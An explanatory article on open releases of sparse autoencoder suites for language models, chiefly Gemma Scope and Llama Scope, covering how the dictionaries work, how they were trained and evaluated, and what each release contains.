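# Open releases of sparse autoencoder suites: Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and their successors

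## What a released suite of sparse autoencoders contains

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, called its dictionary. Researchers train SAEs on language models because the numbers inside a model have no labels, while the learned directions often correspond to something a person can name, such as idioms, legal terms or a particular bridge. A suite is a release of many dictionaries covering the layers of one model or model family. Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope for its Gemma 2 models in the summer of 2024, and a group at Fudan University released Llama Scope for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B that October. Gemma Scope 2 came out in 2025 and Qwen-Scope in 2026. All four support mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs.

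### Activations, layers and sites

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes it through a stack of layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and uses a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token. Every layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token's vector separately. Each part takes the running vector, called the residual stream, as input and adds its output to it. The model's activations are the values at any of these points for a given token in a given text.

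An SAE works at one place in one layer, called its site. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) provides dictionaries for three sites in each layer of the two smaller Gemma 2 models: the attention output, the MLP output, and the residual stream after the MLP output is added. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) covers the same three sites and adds a transcoder, a sparse dictionary trained to predict an MLP layer's output from its input. With 32 layers, four positions per layer and two dictionary sizes, it contains 256 dictionaries.

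### Why single neurons are hard to read

Reading an activation vector one coordinate, or neuron, at a time mostly fails because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic.

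The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents each feature (a concept the model uses) as a direction in the space of activations, and that it has more features than dimensions. A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to each other, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. This packing causes interference, because reading one direction picks up a little of the others. The interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that only a few are present at a time. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a model needs the concept of relativity for a question about Einstein and the concept of eggs for an omelette recipe, but rarely needs both at once.

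*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) showed the effect in very small networks trained to store five artificial features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more than two, in directions that were not all at right angles to each other.

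Polysemantic neurons do not prove that a real language model uses superposition, which means representing more features than it has dimensions. A model could have fewer features than dimensions, all at right angles, and still have polysemantic neurons if the features' directions were rotated away from the coordinate axes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) makes this point and adds that nobody has measured how much superposition and rotation each contribute in a trained model. Readable dictionaries do not prove superposition either, because dictionary methods can recover interpretable directions without it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). An SAE is useful in either case, as long as features are directions and few are active at once.

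### The encoder and the decoder

An SAE has one hidden layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder turns that list back into an approximation of $x$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $x$ has $n$ entries and $f(x)$ has $M$ entries, with $M$ usually many times larger than $n$. Each entry of $f(x)$ belongs to one latent, a learned unit of the dictionary. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries to zero, and a latent fires on a token if its entry is above zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary's directions $d_1, \dots, d_M$, so the second equation is a weighted sum:

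$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

Training adjusts both matrices and both bias vectors to make the squared error $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$ small while keeping few latents active. To keep few latents active, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' activations. The later suites use other choices of $\sigma$ and penalty. Training doesn't specify which concepts the latents should represent, so a person or another model has to guess what each latent stands for from the text on which it fires.

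It helps to distinguish an SAE's "latents", which are its units, from "features", which are concepts inside the language model. Many papers call both "features". Lieberum and colleagues separate the two because whether a given latent matches anything the model uses is an empirical question. A latent might cover half of a feature, or a mixture of two.

### A worked example

Take a site where the activation has only two numbers, and a dictionary with three directions. Suppose the latents stand for French text, legal citations and computer code. Let $\sigma$ be the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Let both biases be zero, and let the encoder read each latent by taking the dot product of the activation with that latent's own direction. For the activation $x = (2, 1)$, the first latent's reading is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.0$. The rest follow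 in the same way:

| Latent | Direction | Encoder's reading | After ReLU | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (French text) | (0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 | (1.20, 1.60) |
| 2 (legal citations) | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.4 | 0.4 | (0.24, −0.32) |
| 3 (computer code) | (−1, 0) | −2.0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Two latents fire, and their contributions add up to the reconstruction $\hat{x} = (1.44, 1.28)$. This misses the true activation by $(0.56, -0.28)$, so the squared error is $0.56^2 + 0.28^2 = 0.392$.

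The first coordinate in this example is a polysemantic neuron. It rises by 0.6 for each unit of either French text or legal citations, so its value alone can't distinguish the two. The example also shows interference. Weights of about 2.29 and 1.04 on the first two directions would reconstruct $x$ exactly, but those directions are not orthogonal (their dot product is −0.28), so each lowers the encoder's reading of the other. A trained encoder can partly correct for this because its weights can differ from the decoder's.

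Now suppose a latent fires only if its reading is above 0.5. The second latent no longer fires, the reconstruction becomes $(1.2, 1.6)$, and the squared error rises to 1.0. The description is shorter but less accurate. The makers of a suite have to choose a balance between brevity and accuracy for every SAE.

### How researchers measure a dictionary

The number of latents in a dictionary is its width: 3 in the example, and from about 16,000 to about a million in Gemma Scope. L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token. Lower is sparser. The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial guess, the average activation $\bar{x}$:

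$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the average activation. If the average activation in the worked example were $(0, 0)$, guessing it would give a squared error of 5 on that one token. The SAE's squared error is 0.392, so the ratio is about 0.08. With the threshold, the ratio would be 0.2.

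Papers compute this differently. Llama Scope reports an "explained variance" that divides by the squared length of $x$ without first subtracting the average. Where the average activation is far from zero, this makes the denominator larger and the score better, so Llama Scope's figures are not directly comparable with Gemma Scope's.

Delta loss measures how much worse a language model predicts the next token when a researcher replaces the activation at one site with its reconstruction and runs the remaining layers. Cunningham and colleagues found that replacing the residual stream at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, a very small open model, with its reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so this is a delta loss of about 0.47.

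A dictionary with a lower FVU can have a higher delta loss. Joseph Bloom's *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (2024) reports both measures for every layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model from OpenAI. The layer 9 dictionary left about 8% of the variance unexplained and raised the loss from 3.3 to 3.45. The layer 11 dictionary left less unexplained, a little under 7%, but raised the loss more, to 3.57.

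In Gemma Scope, delta loss is consistently higher for the residual stream than for the other two sites, although FVU is roughly the same across all three. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because the residual stream is the only channel from earlier layers to later ones, so a small error there affects everything downstream, while one attention or MLP output is a small part of the total. In Llama Scope, the residual-stream dictionaries generally did better than the others on sparsity, explained variance and delta loss, so the pattern may not carry over to other models and recipes.

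Some papers rescale the loss, giving the share of it that a dictionary recovers compared with deleting the activation altogether. This measure can greatly overstate a dictionary's quality, because deleting the residual stream damages a model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reports that a 16-million-latent dictionary scored 98.2% when put into GPT-4, but the same substitution left GPT-4 with the loss of a model trained on a tenth of its compute.

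Good scores on all of these measures would not show that the latents are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could have a latent for every possible vector, so it could reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single active latent and still explain nothing.

### Width and feature splitting

A wider dictionary reconstructs activations better at the same L0, which seems to be a reason to use the widest one available. The role of the extra latents is less clear. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained dictionaries of increasing width on a one-layer transformer and found that latents in a narrow dictionary tended to be replaced by several more specific ones in a wider dictionary. They called this feature splitting. For example, a single latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) became three, each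 with a narrower role.

Splitting makes it unclear which width is right. If a latent for base64 becomes three latents at a larger width, it is hard to say how many features the language model has for base64. Lieberum and colleagues also worry that the sparsity penalty leads wide dictionaries to give common combinations of concepts their own latents, since one active latent is penalized less than two. To let others study this, they released dictionaries for the same site with widths from about 16,000 to 524,000.

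The Llama Scope paper offers a counterexample from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. In the dictionary with about 128,000 latents, one latent fires only on Brexit, while the closest match in the smaller dictionaries is a latent for historical movements in general. The paper concludes that wider dictionaries do learn new features. This is a single case, though, and splitting would also produce a more specific latent alongside a general one in a wider dictionary.

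### What a user downloads

Each dictionary comes as a file of weights and a short configuration file. One layer of *sae-llama-3-8b-32x*, released by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, consists of a 92-byte configuration file and a 2.15-gigabyte weight file. The encoder and decoder matrices each store one number for every pairing of a latent with a coordinate of the activation. With 131,072 latents, 4,096 coordinates and two bytes per number, the two matrices take up 2.15 billion bytes. The language model is a separate download.

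The configuration has to specify the site, because an encoder's output is meaningful only when the activations come from the site it was trained on. For layer 2 of Bloom's GPT-2 release, Neuronpedia's *2-RES-JB* page lists the site as the residual stream entering that layer, along with the width (24,576), the training text and the context length of 128 tokens. Software libraries handle most of this. With SAELens, one line of code loads a Gemma Scope dictionary from the release name and an identifier for the layer and width.

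A user still has to choose among dictionaries. Gemma Scope's main release covers more than 400 combinations of model, layer, site and width. Lieberum and colleagues trained several dictionaries for each combination at different sparsity levels, for a total of over 2,000.

Many suites also come with a website. Neuronpedia, which hosts dictionaries from many groups, has a page for each latent showing the passages on which it fires most strongly and often a short label written by a language model. Users can start looking for a latent for a particular concept by searching the labels, for example in Neuronpedia's *Llama Scope* catalogue. Bloom, who shared similar pages for GPT-2, warned that the strongest examples can be very misleading because they leave out what a latent does the rest of the time.

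### Releases before Gemma Scope

Dictionaries for very small models are cheap to train. Bloom put the cost of one with 50,000 latents for GPT-2 small at about $10 and 20 hours on a single graphics processor. The cost rises with the size of the model, the width of the dictionary and the number of sites, and a study that follows a computation from layer to layer needs dictionaries at many sites. Lieberum and colleagues argued that this expense was limiting research outside industry, which had not happened with cheaper techniques such as probing (training a simple classifier on activations). Results are also harder to reproduce when groups train their own dictionaries, because they are not studying the same objects.

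Through the first half of 2024, the largest dictionaries were trained on models that outsiders could not run. In May, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) described three for the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Fewer than 300 latents fired on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the latents in the widest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. The GPT-4 dictionary from Gao and colleagues followed in June. It also covered one layer, about five-sixths of the way through the model, but only 7% of its latents were dead. Outsiders could look through examples of what these latents fired on, but could not record either model's activations on new text.

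Open releases covered much smaller models. Cunningham and colleagues published their code in September 2023. A few months later, Sam Marks and Aaron Mueller wanted to work on an application of dictionaries but found none to use, so they trained their own and shared them in *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*. They rated the results "decent, but not amazing". GPT-2 small then became the usual test model. Neuronpedia's *GPT2-Small* page lists six releases for it between December 2023 and July 2024. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) announced a full suite for GPT-2 small, with up to 131,072 latents per dictionary. The closest thing to a suite for a modern model was EleutherAI's unfinished *sae-llama-3-8b-32x-v2* (2024).

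| Release | Date | Model | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M | Mainly the residual stream; training code |
| Marks and Mueller | Late 2023 | Pythia-70M | MLP outputs, all 6 layers; 8,192 and 32,768 latents |
| Bloom | February 2024 | GPT-2 small | Residual stream, all 12 layers; 24,576 latents |
| OpenAI | June 2024 | GPT-2 small | Full suite, with code and a viewer |
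| EleutherAI | July 2024 | Llama 3 8B | Residual stream; one layer fully trained, the others early checkpoints |

In July 2024, anyone who wanted already trained SAEs for every layer of a model had to work on GPT-2 small or a smaller model. Models that small are of limited use for the questions that had drawn many people to SAEs. Google DeepMind said that hallucinations and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) arise only in larger models, and it hoped Gemma Scope would let outside researchers study these problems.

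## How Gemma Scope and Llama Scope were trained

Google DeepMind trained Gemma Scope and the Fudan group trained Llama Scope using the same basic steps. Both groups ran a language model on text, shuffled the activations, brought them to a common scale, trained the dictionaries, and converted the weights into a form that users can apply directly. Their resources were very different, however. Google DeepMind could store petabytes of activations and train more than two thousand dictionaries on them, while the Fudan group built a pipeline that can train a dictionary on a single GPU.

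### Text and sites

For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues ran the Gemma 2 models on text from the same distribution as the pretraining data of the first Gemma models. That data is proprietary, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly. For Llama Scope, Zhengfu He and colleagues used SlimPajama, a public collection of web pages, books, code, scientific papers and forum posts, in its original proportions. They truncated every document to 1,024 tokens. Both groups left out the activations of the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text.

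Gemma Scope and Llama Scope differed more in the amount of training text than in its source. Gemma Scope's narrowest dictionaries were trained on 4 billion tokens, those with about a million latents on 16 billion, and the rest on 8 billion. The Llama Scope paper gives no figure, but a replication script in OpenMOSS's *Language Model SAEs*, the Fudan group's code repository, sets 0.8 billion tokens for dictionaries with 32,768 latents and 1.6 billion for those with 131,072. If the release followed this script, a Gemma Scope dictionary with 131,072 latents was trained on five times as much text as a Llama Scope dictionary of the same width.

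The attention dictionaries in the two suites apply at slightly different points. An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, and a final linear map combines their outputs. Gemma Scope's dictionaries apply to the concatenated head outputs before this map, which makes their latents easier to trace to particular heads. Llama Scope's apply to the output of the whole layer, after the map, so each latent corresponds directly to something the layer adds to the residual stream.

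### Collecting and shuffling activations

Activations take up far more space than the text that produces them. Lieberum and colleagues saved each number in four bytes. A residual-stream vector in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so 8 billion tokens at one site require

$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3{,}584 \times 4 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{14}\ \text{bytes},$$

or about 104 tebibytes (TiB). With three sites in each of 42 layers, the 9B model alone needs roughly 13 pebibytes (PiB), where one PiB is 1,024 TiB. Lieberum and colleagues put the figure for the 2B and 9B models together at about 17 PiB. The longer training runs, the 27B model and a reserve of extra tokens brought the total to about 20 PiB.

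The Gemma Scope team calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days typically costs at least ten times less than running the language model again to regenerate them. Saved activations also made it easy to retrain dictionaries at different sparsity levels. Reading the data fast enough was difficult, since training a single dictionary for Gemma 2 9B can use more than one gibibyte per second. The team set up servers that read each stretch of data once and passed it to several training jobs. Jobs running at different speeds did not always get the same data in the same order, so two Gemma Scope dictionaries for one site can differ slightly in their training data as well as in width or sparsity.

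He and colleagues avoided storing activations long-term. Their pipeline fills a buffer with fresh activations, trains on random draws until it has used half of them, and then runs the language model again to refill the buffer. At two bytes per number, the activations for one token take about 8 kilobytes per site, so storing them for 1.6 billion tokens would have required about 13 terabytes per site. The drawback is that training a second dictionary at the same site means generating the same activations again, which may be one reason Llama Scope offers a single sparsity level for each site and width.

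Without shuffling, training batches would be less varied, because tokens from the same document produce similar activations. Gemma Scope's training shuffled activations in groups of about a million. The Llama Scope script sets a buffer of 500,000 activations, which the pipeline reshuffles at each refill. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that a perfect shuffle would bring little improvement but did not test this.

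### Normalization

The length of an activation vector can vary by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. Without a correction, a sparsity penalty that works well at one site would be far too strong or too weak at another. Lieberum and colleagues therefore divided all the activations at a site by one constant, so that their mean squared length was 1. They could then use the same learning rate and threshold settings for every dictionary.

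Llama Scope also scaled activations by one constant per site, chosen to make their average length $\sqrt{4096} = 64$. In both suites, every token at a site is scaled by the same constant, so a token with an unusually long activation vector still has an unusually long one afterward.

### ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU on the same numbers

The two suites use different functions $\sigma$ to determine which latents fire. $\sigma$ acts on the encoder's raw score for each latent, called the pre-activation. Early SAEs used ReLU, which removes only negative scores, and added an L1 penalty on the sum of the rest. TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores. JumpReLU keeps every score above its latent's own threshold.

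The table shows the results of applying all three to the same six pre-activations. One column also gives ReLU's outputs if training lowers every encoder bias by 0.6 to remove weak scores.

| Latent | Pre-activation | ReLU | ReLU with bias lowered by 0.6 | TopK with K = 2 | JumpReLU threshold | JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0 |
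| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| E | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| F | −0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Latents that fire | | 5 | 3 | 2 | | 3 |

Plain ReLU leaves five latents active. Lowering the biases reduces this to three but also subtracts 0.6 from each remaining score, so the reconstruction is too small, which researchers call shrinkage. An L1 penalty directly encourages shrinkage because smaller activations reduce the penalty.

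TopK and JumpReLU leave the surviving scores unchanged. With TopK, whether a latent fires depends on the other latents' scores, so C would fire if B's score were lower. TopK also uses the same number of latents on every token, however complicated the text is. With JumpReLU the number can vary, and a latent with typically small scores, like E, can have a low threshold. Lieberum and colleagues gave this flexibility as one reason for choosing JumpReLU, along with slightly better accuracy at the same sparsity.

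### How Gemma Scope's thresholds are learned

The method comes from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, which Google DeepMind published shortly before Gemma Scope. For a pre-activation $z$ and a threshold $\theta$,

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = z\,H(z - \theta),$$

where $H$ is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Training minimizes the squared error plus a fixed charge $\lambda$ for every active latent:

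$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\,\|f(x)\|_0$$

The last term is the L0 penalty, where $\|f(x)\|_0$ is the number of latents that fire. It doesn't depend on how strongly they fire, so it gives no incentive for shrinkage. It also can't be reduced by rescaling latents, as an L1 penalty can. Halving a latent's encoder weights and bias while doubling its decoder direction halves its L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers who use L1 have to fix the length of the decoder directions or adjust the penalty.

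The best threshold is easy to work out when an activation is just $z$ times one latent's direction, and that direction has length 1. If the latent stays off, the squared error is $z^2$, and if it fires, the error is zero but the sparsity penalty is $\lambda$. Firing lowers the loss only when $z^2 > \lambda$, so the best threshold is $\sqrt{\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.36$, this is 0.6, the threshold of latents C, D and F in the table. In a real dictionary, directions overlap, so the best threshold varies from latent to latent.

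These thresholds are harder to learn by gradient descent, because a tiny change in a threshold usually doesn't affect the loss on a given token. Raising it from 0.600 to 0.601 affects the loss only if the pre-activation lies between those two values. The gradient for a single token is therefore zero almost everywhere, so ordinary training would never move the threshold.

The average loss over all text does change smoothly, however, because some tokens always lie near the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derived its gradient:

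$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}(x)]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x)\,\big|\,\pi_i(x)=\theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i(x) = 2\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x-\hat{x})$$

Here $\pi_i(x)$ is the pre-activation of latent $i$, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how often pre-activations fall right at the threshold. A slight increase in the threshold switches the latent off in those borderline cases. In each case, the error rises by $I_i$ on average and the penalty falls by $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is larger than $I_i$, the gradient is negative and training raises the threshold. In the one-latent case above, $I_i$ equals $\theta^2$ if a latent exactly at its threshold counts as half active, so the gradient is zero at $\theta = \sqrt{\lambda}$, as expected.

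To estimate this gradient from a batch, the method uses a straight-through estimator, a substitute for a derivative that is zero or undefined. The forward calculation keeps the sharp jump. In the backward calculation, the jump has a nonzero slope inside a narrow window of width $\varepsilon$ around the threshold. For a batch of $N$ activations, this gives

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_\alpha)-\lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha)-\theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

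where $K$ is 1 if its input is between −½ and ½, and 0 otherwise. Only tokens inside the window contribute. Gemma Scope uses $\varepsilon = 0.001$, so a pre-activation has to be within 0.0005 of the threshold. A narrower window makes the estimate noisy, and the thresholds may fail to train at all. A wider one gives a biased estimate and a less accurate dictionary.

The L0 penalty, which encourages sparsity, affects only the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights get their gradients from the reconstruction error alone.

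Later users have found this recipe difficult. The post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* describes runs that looked broken for the first billion tokens or more, because L0 barely fell and a stronger penalty seemed to make no difference. A successful run took about 2 billion tokens. If this one person's experience generalizes, Gemma Scope's shortest runs, at 4 billion tokens, were long enough, but Llama Scope's token budget would have been too small for the same method.

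$\lambda$ also determines L0 only indirectly, so reaching a particular sparsity takes trial and error. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* presents a variant of TopK that sets the average number of active latents directly and reconstructs about as well as JumpReLU. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead replaced the penalty with one that grows as L0 moves away from a chosen target. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, this produced dictionaries with L0 close to the target that were about as accurate as those trained with the ordinary penalty. Gemma Scope used the ordinary penalty and varied $\lambda$ to produce dictionaries at several sparsity levels.

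### How Llama Scope selects latents

Zhengfu He and colleagues based Llama Scope on the TopK design that OpenAI had used for its GPT-4 dictionary. Because $K$ is fixed at 50, training needs no sparsity penalty and only minimizes the squared error. They made three changes to this design.

The first change is to the ranking. A latent's effect on the reconstruction depends on its activation and the length of its decoder direction. The original design kept every direction at length 1, which required a correction after each training step. Llama Scope lets the lengths vary and ranks latents by activation times length. Suppose latent B in the table had a direction of length 0.5 and the others had length 1. B's score would be $1.4 \times 0.5 = 0.7$, below C's 0.9, so TopK with $K = 2$ would keep A and C instead of A and B.

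In a direct comparison, this version explained at least 0.05 more of the variance than the original. But He and colleagues suspected a bug in their copy of the original, so the comparison is weak evidence that the change improves accuracy.

The second change is K-annealing. Training starts with $K$, the number of active latents, at 4,096, which equals the number of dimensions, and reduces it to 50 over the first tenth of the steps. When $K$ was 50 from the start, many latents did not become active until about a third of the way through training. Annealing kept almost all latents in use throughout and lowered the error faster, but both runs ended at the same error.

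After training, the Llama Scope team replaced the TopK ranking with a fixed threshold, chosen so that an average of 50 latents fire per token. Whether a latent fires no longer depends on the others, so a complicated passage can have more active latents than a simple one. The switch barely changed the accuracy of the residual-stream dictionaries.

Users who download Llama Scope therefore get JumpReLU dictionaries, although training used TopK. Neuronpedia's page for one of the layer 4 dictionaries, *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K*, lists the architecture as JumpReLU. These dictionaries still differ from Gemma Scope's because all latents in a dictionary share one threshold, while training gave each Gemma Scope latent its own. If latents need different thresholds, as in the table, a shared one will be too high for some and too low for others.

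### Rescaling for release

A dictionary trained on rescaled activations would give wrong results on a model's raw activations, so both groups built the correction into the released weights. If Gemma Scope's training divided the activations at a site by $C$, the release multiplies the thresholds and the decoder bias by $C$ and adjusts the encoder bias to match. Pre-activations and thresholds grow by the same factor, so the same latents fire as in training.

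Llama Scope's release also sets every decoder direction to length 1 and scales the encoder by the old length. In the earlier example, latent B's activation of 1.4 and direction of length 0.5 become an activation of 0.7 and a direction of length 1. The new activation equals the score used for the ranking, so one threshold on activations can replace the ranking.

In both suites, a latent's activation strength is on the same scale as the model's activations at the site it comes from. A value of 20 might be strong at an early layer and weak at a later one, where the residual stream is much larger. Comparing latents between layers therefore requires correcting for scale.

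### What each suite covers

In the table, 16K stands for 16,384 latents, and the larger widths (32K, 65K, 131K, 262K, 524K and 1M) are also powers of two. "Three sites" means the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. Google DeepMind numbers layers from 0. The Llama Scope token counts come from the replication script.

| Model | Layers covered | Sites | Widths | Training tokens per dictionary |
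|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | All | Three sites | 16K, 65K | 4 billion, 8 billion |
| | All | Transcoders | 16K | 4 billion |
| | 12 | Residual stream | 32K, 131K, 262K, 524K | 8 billion |
| | 5, 12, 19 | Residual stream | 1M | 16 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | All | Three sites | 16K, 131K | 4 billion, 8 billion |
| | 20 | Residual stream | 32K, 65K, 262K, 524K | 8 billion |
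| | 9, 20, 31 | Residual stream | 1M | 16 billion |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 9, 20, 31 | Residual stream | 16K, 131K | 4 billion, 8 billion |
| Gemma 2 27B (46 layers) | 10, 22, 34 | Residual stream | 131K | 8 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | All | Three sites and transcoders | 32K, 131K | 0.8 billion, 1.6 billion |

If we count one SAE for each combination of model, layer, site and width, Gemma Scope has 431 SAEs with about 34 million latents, as well as 26 transcoders. These counts are consistent with Lieberum and colleagues' figures of "more than 400" SAEs and "more than 30 million" latents for the main release. The total of over 2,000 SAEs implies about five sparsity levels per combination. There are certainly fewer distinct concepts than latents, because dictionaries for neighbouring layers or different widths overlap heavily.

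Llama Scope has 256 dictionaries, 128 at each of two widths, with about 21 million latents in total. It covers its one model more evenly than Gemma Scope covers either of its two main models, and it includes transcoders at both widths. Gemma Scope is better for studying how width or sparsity affects a dictionary, since Llama Scope has only two widths and one sparsity setting.

### Computing cost

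Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope paper reports that the project used over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In the announcement, Lieberum and colleagues put it at about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the compute for running a larger model to produce Gemma 2 9B's training targets.

The two descriptions agree under a common rule of thumb that training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about $3.2 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and 20% of that is $6.3 \times 10^{22}$. Gemma 2 9B has about 9 billion parameters and was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which comes to about $4.3 \times 10^{23}$ operations, and 15% of that is $6.5 \times 10^{22}$.

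Most of this compute went into training the dictionaries themselves. By the same rule, training one dictionary with 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B takes about $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations. Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for a dictionary of this width, so 8 billion tokens would take about a day. That is manageable for one dictionary, but training five at each of the 126 sites would take about $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ operations, over 40% of the suite's total.

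The Llama Scope paper does not report total training compute. With the token counts in the script, training all 256 dictionaries would take about $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ operations. Running Llama 3.1 8B separately for each dictionary would add at most $4.9 \times 10^{21}$ more. The sum is at most a tenth of Gemma Scope's compute, and most of it may have gone into generating activations. These rough estimates suggest that the Fudan group could cover every layer of a similar-sized model on an academic budget because it used less text and trained far fewer dictionaries.

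### Accuracy at a given sparsity

Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who invented JumpReLU, tested it against TopK and Gated SAEs, an earlier Google DeepMind design that calculates separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. They trained dictionaries of each type with 131,072 latents at three sites in layers 9, 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, and compared delta loss at equal L0. JumpReLU consistently beat Gated and matched or slightly beat TopK. They tested only this one model and called the result a "mild improvement". The choice between JumpReLU and TopK therefore probably matters less to the quality of the two suites than the amount of training data or the number of sparsity levels.

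TopK clearly outperformed ReLU with an L1 penalty in the Llama Scope evaluation. It reduced L0 from around 150 to 50 in the residual-stream dictionaries for layers 7, 15 and 23, while explained variance and delta loss stayed the same or improved. Even with TopK, replacing the residual stream at layer 15 with the wide dictionary's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.162, which corresponds to an 18% increase in perplexity.

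Wider dictionaries did better than narrow ones at the same L0 in both suites. Among the dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the typical latent also fired less often as width increased, as one would expect when the same number of active latents per token comes from a larger set.

Gemma Scope's reconstruction error varies with a token's position in the text, which average scores don't show. The error is close to zero on the first few tokens and then rises quickly. For attention dictionaries it levels off after about 100 tokens, and for MLP dictionaries it peaks around the tenth token and then falls slightly. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that attention layers do more processing when there is more context to draw on, while MLP layers mainly process short local patterns. Scores measured on short prompts may therefore be better than scores on a full page of text.

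Gemma Scope's transcoders had a higher delta loss than its MLP-output SAEs at the same sparsity, whereas earlier work on GPT-2 small had found the opposite. Lieberum and colleagues did not determine why. They list several possible explanations, including that Gemma 2 has a different MLP design, that JumpReLU helps SAEs more than transcoders, and that one of the two implementations contains an error.

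Google DeepMind trained its sparse autoencoders in 32-bit precision, but running the autoencoders and Gemma 2 in 16-bit precision had a negligible effect on delta loss. Using 16-bit precision halves the memory a user needs, and the finding supports the Fudan group's decision to use it throughout. Both groups also tested their autoencoders on chat models, and the Fudan group tested longer texts, with mostly good results.

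### Ratings of individual latents

Google DeepMind's human study used 81 dictionaries, covering every combination of three designs, three sites, three layers and three sparsity levels (L0 near 20, 75 and 150). Five raters each judged one latent from every dictionary, for a total of 405 ratings. They did not know which design a latent came from. They saw text where it fired weakly as well as strongly, and answered "yes", "maybe" or "no" to whether the latent mostly represented a single concept. The three designs got similar ratings.

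The study had 135 ratings per design, enough to detect a large difference but not one of a few percentage points. It also covered only five latents per dictionary, far too few to judge the quality of any single dictionary.

The automatic study was much larger and covered 1,000 latents from each of 154 dictionaries. Google's Gemini Flash model wrote a description of each latent from passages where it fired, then used the description to predict how strongly the latent would fire on each token. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations. Average scores differed only slightly between designs, but scores for latents of the same design varied widely. A dictionary with random weights scored much lower, though still above zero.

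Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same passages it had used to write the description. It could not see the true activations when predicting, but a description that fitted only those passages would still have scored well.

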